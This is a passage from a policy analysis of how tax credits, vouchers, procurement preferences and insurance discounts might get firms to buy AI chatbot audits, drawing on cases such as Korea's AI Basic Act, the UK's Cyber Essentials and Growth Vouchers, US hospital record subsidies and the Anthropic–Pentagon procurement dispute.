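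A tax credit for the agency's audit could use some of the same rules as the training credits before Congress. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the AI Workforce Training Act, which would repay employers 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, and would not let them claim two tax benefits for the same expense. A limit per company would suit audits better than a limit per employee, because the cost of checking a chatbot depends little on how many people work at the agency.

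The rate would have to be higher than 30%. The audit costs $40,000 and is worth $25,000 to the agency, so the credit has to cover a gap of $15,000, and a 30% credit covers only $12,000. A 40% credit comes to $16,000, but the agency would receive it about a year after paying the auditor. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth about $14,500 when the agency pays. The credit would need to be just over 41%, assuming the law also reduced the agency's deduction for the audit by the amount of the credit. If the government wanted the agency to spend another $10,000 on fixing what the auditor found, a single credit for both would have to exceed 55% of the combined $50,000.

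ARI's threshold would not suit this credit because an agency that bought the same audit every year would qualify only once, although a chatbot needs checking whenever the model behind it changes. A flat credit with a cap, for example $17,000 per company per year, would support repeat audits and keep the cost to the public predictable. But it would also pay agencies that would have bought the audit anyway.

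Relabelling would be easier to control for audits than for research, because an audit has an outside supplier, a contract and an invoice. The most likely abuse is that a consultant rebuilds the chatbot and bills the whole job as an audit. Congress could require a separate contract for the audit and bar auditors who have worked on the system or have ownership ties to the agency. The IRS has no expertise in AI audits, so it would need a list of approved auditors from a body that has that expertise, much as Singapore's AI Verify Foundation accredits testers.

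A voucher would suit the smallest agencies better than a tax credit. At a 10% annual discount rate, a $15,000 voucher on the day of the audit is worth as much to an agency as a $16,500 credit a year later. A voucher also works for a city or hospital that files no tax return.

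## Do buyers and insurers get firms to adopt safety practices?

Even a city that cannot use a tax credit can favour software suppliers that have checked their AI systems. The supplier gets no money for the check, but it has a better chance of a sale. This incentive lasts only as long as the buyer keeps asking for checks, and it does not affect firms that never sell to that buyer. Insurers can create a similar incentive by charging audited customers less.

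### A better chance of a sale

Suppose five travel agencies have equal chances of winning a contract to arrange a city's staff travel, which would bring the winner $100,000 in profit. The city then announces that it will choose among agencies with audited chatbots, if there are any. As before, an audit costs an agency $15,000 more than it is worth to the agency. If four agencies have bought audits, the fifth has no chance of winning without one and a one-in-five chance with one. That chance is worth $20,000, which is more than the $15,000 net cost. All five therefore buy audits without the city spending anything.

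With ten bidders the preference is too weak to bring in everyone. Six audited agencies would each have an expected gain of about $16,700, but a seventh would cut that to about $14,300, less than the audit's net cost. In general, if *P* is the total profit on the contracts where the preference applies, the number of firms that will buy an audit because of it is at most

*P* / (*C* − *B*).

If the city and its neighbours awarded three such contracts a year and accepted the same audit for each, the limit would rise from 6 to 20, so all ten agencies would buy an audit. A preference shared by many public buyers is therefore much more effective than a single city's rule at getting firms to buy audits.

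Each of the five agencies pays $15,000 for an audit and has the same one-in-five chance of winning as before the rule. They will probably raise their bids to recover some of that money, so taxpayers may still pay for part of the audits.

### South Korea's preference for assessed AI

Article 35 of South Korea's AI Basic Act creates a procurement preference. A company that offers products or services using high-impact AI "shall endeavor" to assess their effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand. Public bodies that intend to use such products "shall give priority consideration" to those that have been assessed. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026) quotes this wording from the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. Article 30 gives certified products a similar priority.

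The preference is the main legal pressure on companies to do the assessment, because the government cannot fine them or order corrections if they skip it. But Article 35 does not define "priority consideration". An official could use it only to break ties between equal bids, or could come close to excluding unassessed products, which would be worth far more to a company that had done the assessment. More than a year before the Act took effect, Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a client briefing from a Seoul law firm, advised companies that wanted the purchasing advantage to prepare for assessment and certification.

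So far the preference covers very little. The ministry's guidelines leave out most systems in which a person makes the final decision. They include fully automated hiring and some fully automated decisions about public services, but the government has acknowledged that few uses besides highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify, so examples of public bodies applying the preference are hard to find. Under this definition, a supplier can also leave the high-impact category by having an employee approve the system's decisions. This adds little safety unless the employee examines each case instead of approving everything.

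The assessment is also weaker than an audit, because Article 35 lets the company assess its own product. Park explains that the ministry applies the Act's duties to firms that supply AI to others. If a company buys recruitment software and uses it to choose staff, the ministry treats that company as a user protected by the Act. The preference therefore applies to vendors but not to most deployers. Companies that do the assessment early may have to repeat some of the work, since the ministry plans to revise its assessment guidelines once the EU issues its own template.

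### Green buildings in California

A government that changes only its own purchases can still affect private ones. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings, but not private developers' buildings, to meet an environmental standard. The standard was nearly always LEED, the certification run by the US Green Building Council. They examined whether private developers in those cities also adopted LEED faster.

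The two economists matched 26 cities that had adopted such a rule with 180 that had not, based on population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They counted private buildings registered for LEED between 2001 and 2008. Each year that a rule had been in force was associated with about 2.1 more private registrations, roughly 30% of the average city's total of 7.4. In 80 cities that bordered an adopter but had no rule of their own, registrations were about 12% higher than in similar cities elsewhere.

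Simcoe and Toffel also found that about 9 more architects, contractors and other professionals a year passed the LEED exam in cities with a rule, 22% above the average, though this result was only marginally significant. Developers had been waiting for experts while experts waited for clients, and a guaranteed stream of public buildings seems to have helped get both to start. Two other explanations fit the data less well. The rules' effect was no stronger in greener cities, as it should have been if they had worked by making people aware of LEED. It was also, if anything, stronger in large markets, when it should have been stronger in small ones if the rules had worked by helping existing suppliers cut prices.

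The evidence is good but not conclusive. In a comparison of cities before and after adoption, the effect in the 26 adopting cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant, although it held up among the neighbours. Developers who register are also only stating that they intend to seek certification. LEED gives more weight to a building's design than to its energy use, so the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed.

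AI auditing has a similar deadlock, with few agreed standards and few firms able to do the work. A public requirement could give auditors a reason to train staff, whom private deployers could then hire. But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys little or where buyers gain little directly. US governments accounted for 26% of spending on building maintenance and repair, and certified buildings rented for 3% to 5% more. By contrast, public bodies buy few travel chatbots, and customers cannot see whether one has passed an audit. The comparison is closer for AI used in hospitals and schools, where the public sector is a large customer in many countries.

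A purchasing rule with a single pass mark can also weaken safety practices, because suppliers who would have gone further may do only enough to pass.

### Cyber Essentials

Since 2014, the UK government has required a security certificate, Cyber Essentials, for central government contracts that involve personal data or certain IT services. The certificate covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defence against malware, and prompt software updates. At the basic level, a firm answers a questionnaire and a certification body reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Both certificates last a year.

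Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which DSIT commissioned, surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. The first group gave these main reasons for getting certified:

| Single main reason | Share of 604 respondents |
|---|---|
| A contract required it | 35% |
| To reassure customers about IT security | 19% |
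| A customer required it | 17% |
| To improve the organisation's own security | 16% |
| To attract new customers | 6% |
| To stand out from competitors | 2% |
| Other reasons | 5% |

About half of these organisations got the certificate mainly because a buyer demanded it, and about one in six mainly for security. On average, a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required it. About 15% already required certificates from their own suppliers, and another third were considering it.

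However, requiring certificates may do little to improve security. Pye Tait asked certified organisations how far they would have put the five protections in place without the scheme, and their average scores were between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are right, the contract condition mostly produced proof of protections that firms would have had anyway. That proof still has some value to buyers, who would otherwise have to ask every bidder about its firewalls.

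The answers are probably too flattering, because organisations tend to overestimate what they would have done without certification. Some of those interviewed had found gaps only during the process. One large business discovered 500 to 600 computers near the end of their supported life that nobody was tracking. The sample was also not random. The researchers relied on certification bodies to pass on the survey, and firms that cared about security may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, some interviewees complained that certification was a formality for winning contracts.

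A government could probably get most of its AI suppliers to obtain an audit certificate within a few years. Whether the systems it bought were safer would depend on what the certificate required, and a chatbot's behaviour is much harder to define and check than the five protections in the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme.

### When the buyer stops asking

The US government tried a similar condition for software and dropped it. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to following a set of secure development practices. The government approved a common form for this in March 2024. Producers signed the form with no outside check, so the requirement was weaker than an audit.

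OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, less than two years after approving the form. Its director, Russell Vought, called the policy "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Agencies may still ask for the form. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises contractors, expected the change to create more uncertainty for software companies because each agency can now set its own terms (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). A single form that satisfied every agency had let companies spread the cost of compliance over many sales, and spreading the cost this way led the ten agencies in the earlier example to buy audits.

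Steve Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, disputed that the rule was a heavy burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner (2026) wrote that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly follow the practices and produce the evidence in its normal work. His group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the underlying federal framework.

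If Lipner is right, the requirement added little to what mature companies already did, and they will carry on as before. It could have changed the behaviour of less careful companies, which now have less reason to keep up any improvements. Nobody appears to have measured whether it did, and a before-and-after comparison would be difficult because the only records from when the requirement was in force are the companies' own statements.

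Buyers can easily create and remove preferences without new legislation. A company deciding in 2024 whether to spend heavily on meeting the rule would have been wise to assume that a new administration might cancel it. The Korean preference is more secure because only parliament can repeal it, although the ministry can weaken it through its guidelines.

### When the buyer objects to a safety limit

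A large customer can also punish a supplier for being too restrictive. In early 2026, Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over the use of its model Claude, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it considered unsafe. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, and said private suppliers should not dictate how the military operates.

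The talks broke down in February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), and Anthropic sued.

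Two courts have reached different results under different legal provisions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, had given the company no chance to respond, and had misunderstood how its technology works. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*) but barred the wider campaign against the company.

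On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about another rule the department had used. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon regarded as authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what a company does, not its motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

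The Pentagon makes a serious argument that a military relying on a model needs to know the supplier will not switch off a function during an operation, and that elected governments, not companies, normally decide how armed forces may act. Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline to sell a product for purposes it considers dangerous, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The appeals court's ruling weakens Anthropic's position in defence work, because a provider that refuses now risks losing business with every contractor that works for the Pentagon, as well as the contract itself.

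The dispute was about limits on use, not audits or incident reports. A defence department could object to a supplier's restrictions and still demand that an independent auditor test the model for reliability. The case shows how much depends on which practices a government counts as safety. Public bodies that want suppliers to keep limits on use would have to write that into their contracts.

### How an insurance discount would work

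An insurer can afford to discount a premium for an audit that lowers the claims it expects to pay. Suppose the travel agency pays $10,000 a year for cover, and the insurer expects $6,000 in claims and uses the rest for its costs and profit. If an audit halves the expected claims, the insurer can cut the premium by up to $3,000. At that rate, the discount from one audit would take five years to close the agency's $15,000 gap. If the agency had to repeat the audit every year to keep the discount, the gap would never close.

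Insurers also save nothing when a safety practice prevents harm that would never have become a claim. If the agency's policy made it pay the first $1,000 of any loss, an award the size of Moffatt's C$812 would cost the insurer nothing, and neither would customers who gave up on getting compensation. A discount therefore rewards the agency for avoiding large, well-documented losses. It would not reflect most of the $60,000 benefit to other people in the worked example.

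A discount can also make financial sense for the insurer without making anyone safer. Suppose half of all agencies are careful and cost their insurer $2,000 a year each in claims, while the other half are careless and cost $10,000. If only the careful ones buy audits, the insurer can charge them $8,000 less than the others, even if the audits changed nothing. Careless agencies then have a strong reason to get audited too. If the audit makes them careful, the discount has improved safety. If they only file the report, average claims among audited agencies will rise towards $6,000, and the insurer will withdraw the discount.

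### What cyber insurance shows

The same question applies to the best-known figure in cyber insurance. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's anniversary, the speaker said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and cited this as proof that the scheme works. The National Cyber Security Centre had earlier reported, based on claims in 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. A gap that large would justify a big discount, but it does not show how many claims the certificate prevented, because careful organisations are more likely to get certified.

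Some independent evidence suggests that the protections themselves work. Pye Tait cites a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, in which the five protections fully dealt with 69% of the 137 weaknesses found and partly dealt with another 29%. This supports the view that the protections cause some of the difference in claims, but it doesn't show how much.

Insurance did almost nothing to persuade British organisations to get certified in cyber security. Certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can have £25,000 of cyber cover at no extra charge. Of those surveyed, 55% qualified and accepted it, and they rated its value at 6.6 out of 10 on average. But hardly any named it as their main reason for getting certified. Some found the cover too small, and others already had better policies.

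Insurers may influence firms more by deciding whom to cover than by offering discounts. Kirbys, a small law firm in Yorkshire, found it easier to buy separate cyber insurance after certification, and its broker said the certificate signalled to insurers that the firm took the risk seriously. For this to happen widely, brokers and underwriters need to know what a certificate means. DSIT's *Insuring Resilience*, a study of cyber insurance for small and medium-sized firms, recommended specialist training for both. It is harder for AI insurers to work out what an audit is worth because they have far fewer past claims to draw on.

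### Insurance and procurement for AI

At the start of 2026, some insurers were trying to avoid AI risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published that January, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about excluding AI from their policies, "one way or the other". Insurers that exclude AI can't offer firms lower premiums for adopting AI safety practices. Some specialist cover was available, such as the insurance that Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It covers losses from faulty AI, including chatbot errors, and pays out if a model performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. Firms must have their model assessed to get this cover.

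Brundage and colleagues want governments to create demand for AI insurance by requiring the frontier AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover for AI-related risks, through either a special policy or a general one. Each company would then have to satisfy an insurer, which would have a financial reason to ask for an audit. The proposal relies on insurers being willing to sell the cover and able to judge the risk. Two of the paper's many contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI systems, and could benefit from the proposal.

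The paper's other, more direct proposal is that governments put audit requirements into public contracts, with the strictest for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. It grades audits into four levels of assurance according to how much an auditor can verify without relying on the company's word. It recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible. A buyer could therefore ask for a specific level, much as a British buyer can ask for Cyber Essentials or its independently tested version.

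The timing of these checks would be harder to copy. A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts a year, and a Korean company assesses its product before offering it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that each audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. A contract that used this rule would have to let the buyer suspend payment or demand a new check mid-term. By contrast, a preference applied only when bids come in gives the supplier no reason to repeat the audit after winning.

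## Do subsidies bring in firms that would not have acted anyway?

A subsidy, unlike a procurement preference, pays every eligible firm that claims it, including those that would have bought an audit anyway. Officials cannot identify these firms from their applications, so the government cannot easily tell how many of the audits it paid for happened because of the subsidy.

### The cost of an extra audit

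Suppose 300 chatbot deployers would each buy a $40,000 audit without help. The government offers a $20,000 voucher, and 500 deployers use it, including those 300. The government spends $10 million and gains 200 audits, so each extra audit costs the government $50,000, more than the full price of an audit.

In general, if *U* firms use a voucher worth *V*, and *D* of them would have acted anyway, each extra audit costs

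*V* × *U* / (*U* − *D*).

A bigger voucher attracts more firms, but it also pays more to firms that would have accepted a smaller one. In the table, each additional $10,000 is assumed to bring in another 100 firms.

| Voucher | Firms using it | Extra audits | Total cost | Cost per extra audit | Cost of each audit added by the latest $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 400 | 100 | $4 million | $40,000 | $40,000 |
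| $20,000 | 500 | 200 | $10 million | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $30,000 | 600 | 300 | $18 million | $60,000 | $80,000 |

Raising the voucher from $20,000 to $30,000 costs $8 million, of which $5 million goes to the 500 firms that would have used the smaller voucher. The increase adds 100 audits, and an official who looked only at the average cost would underestimate their cost by a quarter.

A government could exclude firms that have already had an audit. That saves money only if many of the 300 have had one, and it gives nothing to firms that acted early. If the government announces the voucher long in advance, some of the 300 will delay their audits to get it. Those audits will look as if the voucher caused them, and the firms' chatbots will go unchecked in the meantime.

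### Paying American hospitals

An evaluator can find out how many firms would have acted anyway by asking the recipients or by looking at similar organisations that could not claim the subsidy. The best-known example of the second method comes from American hospitals, which the 2009 HITECH Act paid to adopt electronic health records.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used the American Hospital Association's yearly survey to compare 4,268 hospitals that could be paid for adopting electronic records with 851 that could not, from 2008 to 2015. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards (American Hospital Association, 2017). Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers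 dramatic results*, 2017).

Annual growth in adoption rose by 11 percentage points among hospitals eligible for the payments and by 3.2 points among ineligible hospitals. If the ineligible hospitals show what would have happened anyway, the payments added about 7.8 points a year, a little over half of the 14.2-point annual rise at eligible hospitals. On that assumption, the rest would have happened without the payments.

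Acute care hospitals received $21 billion, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, or about $4.9 million for each eligible hospital in the study. An extra 7.8 percentage points a year over the five years from 2011 adds up to 39% of those hospitals, or roughly 1,660. That works out very roughly to nearly $13 million per extra adopter. The money also bought more than adoption, because hospitals had to use the records in specified ways to qualify.

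The comparison could overstate or understate the effect of the payments. The payments went to acute care hospitals, so the ineligible hospitals were other kinds, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, which had barely started to adopt. If acute care hospitals were about to speed up for other reasons, the comparison overstates the effect. But the programme also gave software companies a much larger market, and ineligible hospitals could buy the resulting products. If they did, the payments caused some of their 3.2-point acceleration, and the comparison understates the effect.

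Adler-Milstein concluded that governments should perhaps use incentives more widely where markets fail. For AI audits, the result supports only the narrower claim that a very large payment, together with Medicare payment cuts from 2015 for hospitals that fell short, led a whole sector to adopt a well-defined product within a few years. An audit voucher would be worth perhaps a hundredth as much or less per recipient, and buyers of AI audits have few agreed standards to use.

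### A voucher that few firms wanted

In January 2022 the UK government launched Help to Grow: Digital, a £296 million scheme to help small and medium-sized firms buy software. Vouchers paid half the price of an approved product for up to a year, to a maximum of £5,000 per firm. The government hoped to reach 100,000 firms in about three and a half years. It received 1,507 applications and issued 1,377 vouchers, of which firms used only 830, according to RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023), which the government commissioned. The government ended the scheme in February 2023, citing low take-up in its closure notice, *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow*.

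Many of the firms that used the vouchers already knew what they wanted. RSM asked 17 users whether they would have bought the product anyway, and 6 said yes. One had been using a free version and wanted a cheaper upgrade. In a follow-up survey, however, 75% of respondents said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. Only 106 firms answered that survey, about 9% of those approached.

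Taken at face value, the two sources imply that between a quarter and a third of the vouchers went to firms that would have bought anyway. The discounts totalled about £824,000, so each extra purchase cost £1,300 to £1,500 in discounts. That figure excludes the website, the national advertising and the staff who vetted suppliers. Those costs would have been trivial per firm if 100,000 firms had taken part, but only 830 did, so they may well have exceeded the discounts.

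Both estimates also depend on firms' accounts of what they would have done without the discount. A firm that received a discount may feel obliged to say it mattered. A firm that had already chosen its product may forget how long it had put off buying it. RSM planned to check these answers against a comparison group but dropped the plan when the scheme closed early.

### Vouchers for AI in South Korea

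Since 2020, South Korea has run a voucher scheme that pays for adopting AI products rather than for checking them. The government covers up to 80% of a project's cost for small and medium-sized firms and 70% for mid-sized ones. Firms can count staff time and other in-kind contributions towards the rest, so some pay as little as 2% to 5% in cash, according to the OECD's 2026 profile of the programme. Most vouchers are worth up to 200 million won, about $138,500.

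The voucher scheme supported 225 projects in 2020 and 350 in 2022. The government then cut the budget from 98 billion won to 27.6 billion by 2025, partly because it judged that the vouchers had largely succeeded in creating a market. For 2026 it planned 130 projects with 25.2 billion won, according to Digital Today (2026), or about 194 million won each. Officials choose which projects to fund, so the number of projects mostly reflects the budget and is weak evidence of how many firms wanted a voucher.

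The Gyeonggi Research Institute, a Korean policy institute, compared firms that received vouchers with firms that did not, both before and after the vouchers were given. It estimated that recipients' employment grew by about 6 percentage points more and their sales by about 30% more. The OECD notes in its profile that early adopters tend to be more innovative, so some of the difference may come from the kind of firm that applies.

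This comparison measures growth, not adoption, so even a perfect version would not measure additionality. If AI raises sales, recipients would have outgrown other firms even if they would all have bought the same AI product without a voucher, and the government would have caused none of the difference. To find out what the vouchers added, the institute would have needed to know how many unsuccessful applicants and ineligible firms bought AI with their own money.

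The programme's administrators also report productivity gains of 37.6% to 45% for supported firms, depending on the year, and 864 jobs linked to the vouchers by 2023. The OECD describes no comparison group for these figures, so they include whatever the firms would have achieved anyway.

For audits, the most useful part of the Korean example is the price firms pay. Five percent of a $40,000 audit is $2,000, a price almost any firm might accept, including those that will never read the auditor's report. The UK's half-price voucher attracted fewer firms but probably more serious ones. What Works Growth's *Lessons for business support schemes from a large RCT in the UK* makes the same point about a British advice voucher. Asking firms to pay a share keeps some away but makes the rest more committed to making changes.

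### A declaration in exchange for a software subsidy

Japan attached a security condition to its general software subsidy. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body, has run a scheme called SECURITY ACTION since April 2017, in which small firms declare that they are working on information security. For one star, a firm promises to work on a list of basic measures, currently six, according to IPA's *SECURITY ACTION 管理システム 利用者マニュアル*. For two stars, it must also complete a five-minute self-assessment and publish a security policy. Nobody outside the firm has to check either declaration.

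In April 2018, Japan's national subsidy for buying software began requiring a SECURITY ACTION self-declaration, and applications rose that year. The total number of declarations passed 100,000 in July 2020, according to IPA's *SECURITY ACTION 自己宣言数が 10 万件を突破！* (2020). It then grew by about 100,000 every year and a half and passed 400,000 in April 2025, according to IPA's *SECURITY ACTION 自己宣言数が40万件を突破！* (2025). Several cities and regional bodies added the same requirement to their own subsidies.

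IPA's *2023年度宣言事業者における情報セキュリティ対策の実態調査* (2024) reports an early 2024 survey of 5,577 of the firms and sole traders that had declared. Respondents could choose several reasons for declaring; 75.1% chose the subsidy requirement, and only 24.4% said they had wanted to improve their security. One wrote that the firm would probably not have declared if the subsidy had not required it. Most of the declarations would therefore not have been made without the requirement, which cost the government almost nothing to add.

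What firms did afterwards is less impressive:

| Answer | Share of 5,577 respondents |
|---|---|
| Had trained staff in security rules in the past year, or planned to within a year | 30.7% |
| Had checked whether they followed the basic measures, or planned to | 21.2% |
| Had prepared for a security incident, or planned to | 16.7% |
| Had done none of the listed things and planned none | 18.3% |
| Did not know whether they held one star or two | 22.7% |
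| Saw no particular benefit from declaring | 33.7% |

Only about one firm in five had checked, or planned to check, the measures that every declarer had promised to work on. The others may still have kept their promise, because a firm can follow basic measures without a formal check. About half of the respondents who gave a date had declared since the start of 2023, which left them little time to act.

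About 23% of firms said their managers had become more aware of security, and a similar share said this of their staff. A few described buying security products or setting up a response team. The survey had no comparison group of similar firms that made no declaration, so it cannot show how many firms would have made these changes anyway. A condition like Japan's on a subsidy for AI chatbots would probably produce many declarations too. A government that wanted audits would have to ask for more than a declaration, which a firm can make in five minutes.

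### Why firms leave money unclaimed

Help to Grow: Digital offered vouchers of up to £5,000 to hundreds of thousands of eligible firms, and almost none claimed one. RSM's interviews suggest several causes, the clearest being that firms had not heard of the scheme. Software suppliers told more applicants about it (27%) than any government channel did. The simple model, in which a firm claims a voucher whenever the voucher and the firm's own benefit together exceed the cost, does not account for this lack of awareness.

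Narrow rules kept other firms out. Firms with fewer than five employees could not apply until July 2022, yet they made up 46% of eligible applicants by the end. The scheme covered 37 products from three categories, and some of the best-known suppliers were missing. Several firms wanted products it did not cover, such as cyber security software. Officials had designed the scheme cautiously after cases of fraud in pandemic support programmes. A government subsidising AI audits might be similarly cautious and accept only accredited testers. Singapore had accredited five by October 2026, so a voucher restricted to them would leave firms with little choice.

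An earlier British scheme, the Growth Vouchers Programme, offers better evidence on what happens after a firm obtains a voucher. It paid half the cost of business advice, up to £2,000. Adams, Davies and colleagues (2016), in *Growth Vouchers Programme Evaluation*, surveyed firms six months after they entered and found that only 32% of those with a voucher had used it. The firms that did not plan to use theirs gave these reasons, among others:

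- 40% could not find a suitable adviser on the programme's website.
- 36% could not afford their half of the cost.
- 32% had no time to find an adviser before the voucher expired.
- 22% thought the advice would not help them.
- 19% found advice for free elsewhere.

The application paperwork seems to matter less than choosing a supplier, finding the money and making time for the purchase. In Help to Grow: Digital, 84% of surveyed applicants were satisfied with the time the application and decision took, though the survey would have missed firms that gave up halfway. Almost half of the firms in RSM's follow-up survey needed extra help to connect the new software to their existing systems, and IPA's respondents complained of too few staff and too little expertise.

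Distrust of advisers also plays a part. Only half of the firms that used the Growth Vouchers website were satisfied with the quality of the advisers on it, and 41% were satisfied with the cost. A travel agency would have at least as much trouble judging an AI auditor. A voucher does not solve that problem, and a short expiry date makes it worse.

### The people inside the firm

A firm may reject a profitable practice because the people who have to carry it out would be worse off. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) tested this among football manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan.

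Economists invented a tool that cuts more of a ball's pentagonal panels from each sheet of artificial leather. It lowered total costs by about 1%, a useful saving in an industry with average profit margins of 8%. In May 2012 they gave the tool to 35 randomly chosen firms, its value in cash ($300) to 18 others, and nothing to 79. After 15 months, only 5 of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

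When the economists asked owners why they had not adopted the tool, the most common answer was resistance from employees. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece. The tool slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so it lowered their pay while the owner kept the savings. Some cutters told their employers the tool did not work well. One of the largest firms in the city, which paid its cutters a fixed salary plus a bonus, bought 40 of the tools after receiving nothing in the experiment.

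In September 2013 the economists ran a second experiment among the 31 original firms still in business. They reminded every owner about the tool. At 15 randomly chosen firms, they also offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use it. Among firms that had not yet adopted the tool, 5 of 13 in the bonus group did so within six months, compared with 0 of 13 in the other group.

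Few firms adopted, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. If the same five firms would have adopted with or without a bonus, a random draw would have put all five in the bonus group only about 2% of the time. The median firm's savings were about $413 a month, enough to recover the $270 in bonuses in less than a month. Owners had still not offered bonuses themselves, either because they had not thought of it or because changing how they paid people was too much trouble.

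An AI audit may create a similar conflict. The employee who built the travel agency's chatbot has to collect records and answer the auditor's questions on top of normal work, and the result may be a list of that employee's mistakes. The same employee is the person most likely to advise the owner on whether an audit is worthwhile. A $20,000 voucher paid to the firm does not address this conflict, but giving the employee a few hundred dollars or a couple of days off might.

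The football makers' cutting tool already paid for itself, though, so removing the employees' objection was enough. The audit costs the agency $40,000 but is worth only $25,000 to it, and no staff bonus would close that gap. Bonuses would increase adoption only among firms for which an audit is already worth its price. If such firms exist, some of the 700 deployers that do not buy audits in the first example would cost less to persuade than the table suggests.

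### Drawing lots for audit vouchers

A government could measure additionality by holding a lottery for audit vouchers among eligible deployers that apply. A year later, it would compare the share of winners and losers that had bought an audit. Because chance alone decides who gets a voucher, the difference between the two groups estimates the voucher's effect.

A fair comparison counts every firm that won a voucher, whether or not the firm used it. Comparing only the firms that used their vouchers with the firms that did not win one would bring back the original selection problem, because the most willing firms are the ones that use their vouchers.

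The number of firms needed depends on the size of the effect. Write *p*₁ for the share that buys an audit without a voucher and *p*₂ for the share with one. For the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 firms in each group. A rise from 30% to 50%, as in the first example, takes about 90. A rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090.

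Suppose the trial finds that 20% of firms buy an audit without the offer of a voucher and 30% buy one when offered a $20,000 voucher. Of 290 firms offered the voucher, 87 bought an audit, and about 58 would have done so anyway. If all 87 used the voucher, the government paid $1.74 million for 29 extra audits, or $60,000 each. A survey asking the 87 firms whether the voucher had mattered could easily have given a much lower cost per extra audit. The government could also randomly assign vouchers of different sizes to measure how many audits the last $10,000 of the voucher adds.

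The Growth Vouchers Programme was a lottery of this kind. It ran from January 2014 to March 2015 and was open to English firms with fewer than 50 employees that had not paid for strategic advice in the previous three years. More than 20,000 firms entered the main trial. After each firm described its needs and chose a type of advice, a random draw gave vouchers to three quarters of them. Adams and colleagues found that the firms that received vouchers and those that did not were very similar, as expected with random assignment.

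Adams and colleagues also asked voucher users what they would have done without the programme, and 15% said they would have bought the same advice at full price. The average for similar programmes is more than 30%. Because vouchers were allocated by lottery, this answer can be checked by comparing firms with and without one. If vouchers had merely replaced advice that firms would have paid for, firms with a voucher should have bought less advice elsewhere. The survey found no significant difference, but it would probably have missed one this small. Only a third of voucher holders used their voucher, so 15% of users is only about 5% of all holders, and the survey reached just 319 firms in the group without vouchers.

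Later research used official records as well as surveys. Nunez Chaim, Overman and Riom (2024), in *Does subsidising business advice improve firm performance?*, found that the programme raised turnover by 8.2%, though the gain lasted only a year and may have come partly at the expense of other firms. They also matched voucher users to similar-looking firms, as an evaluator without a lottery would, and found that this method overstated the effects. The Korean comparison, which had no lottery, could overstate the effects for the same reason.

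Creative Credits, an earlier British scheme, used a lottery to award small firms £4,000 towards working with designers and other creative businesses. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Creative Credits*, the scheme's evaluators argued that the government's usual evaluation methods would have missed their main results.

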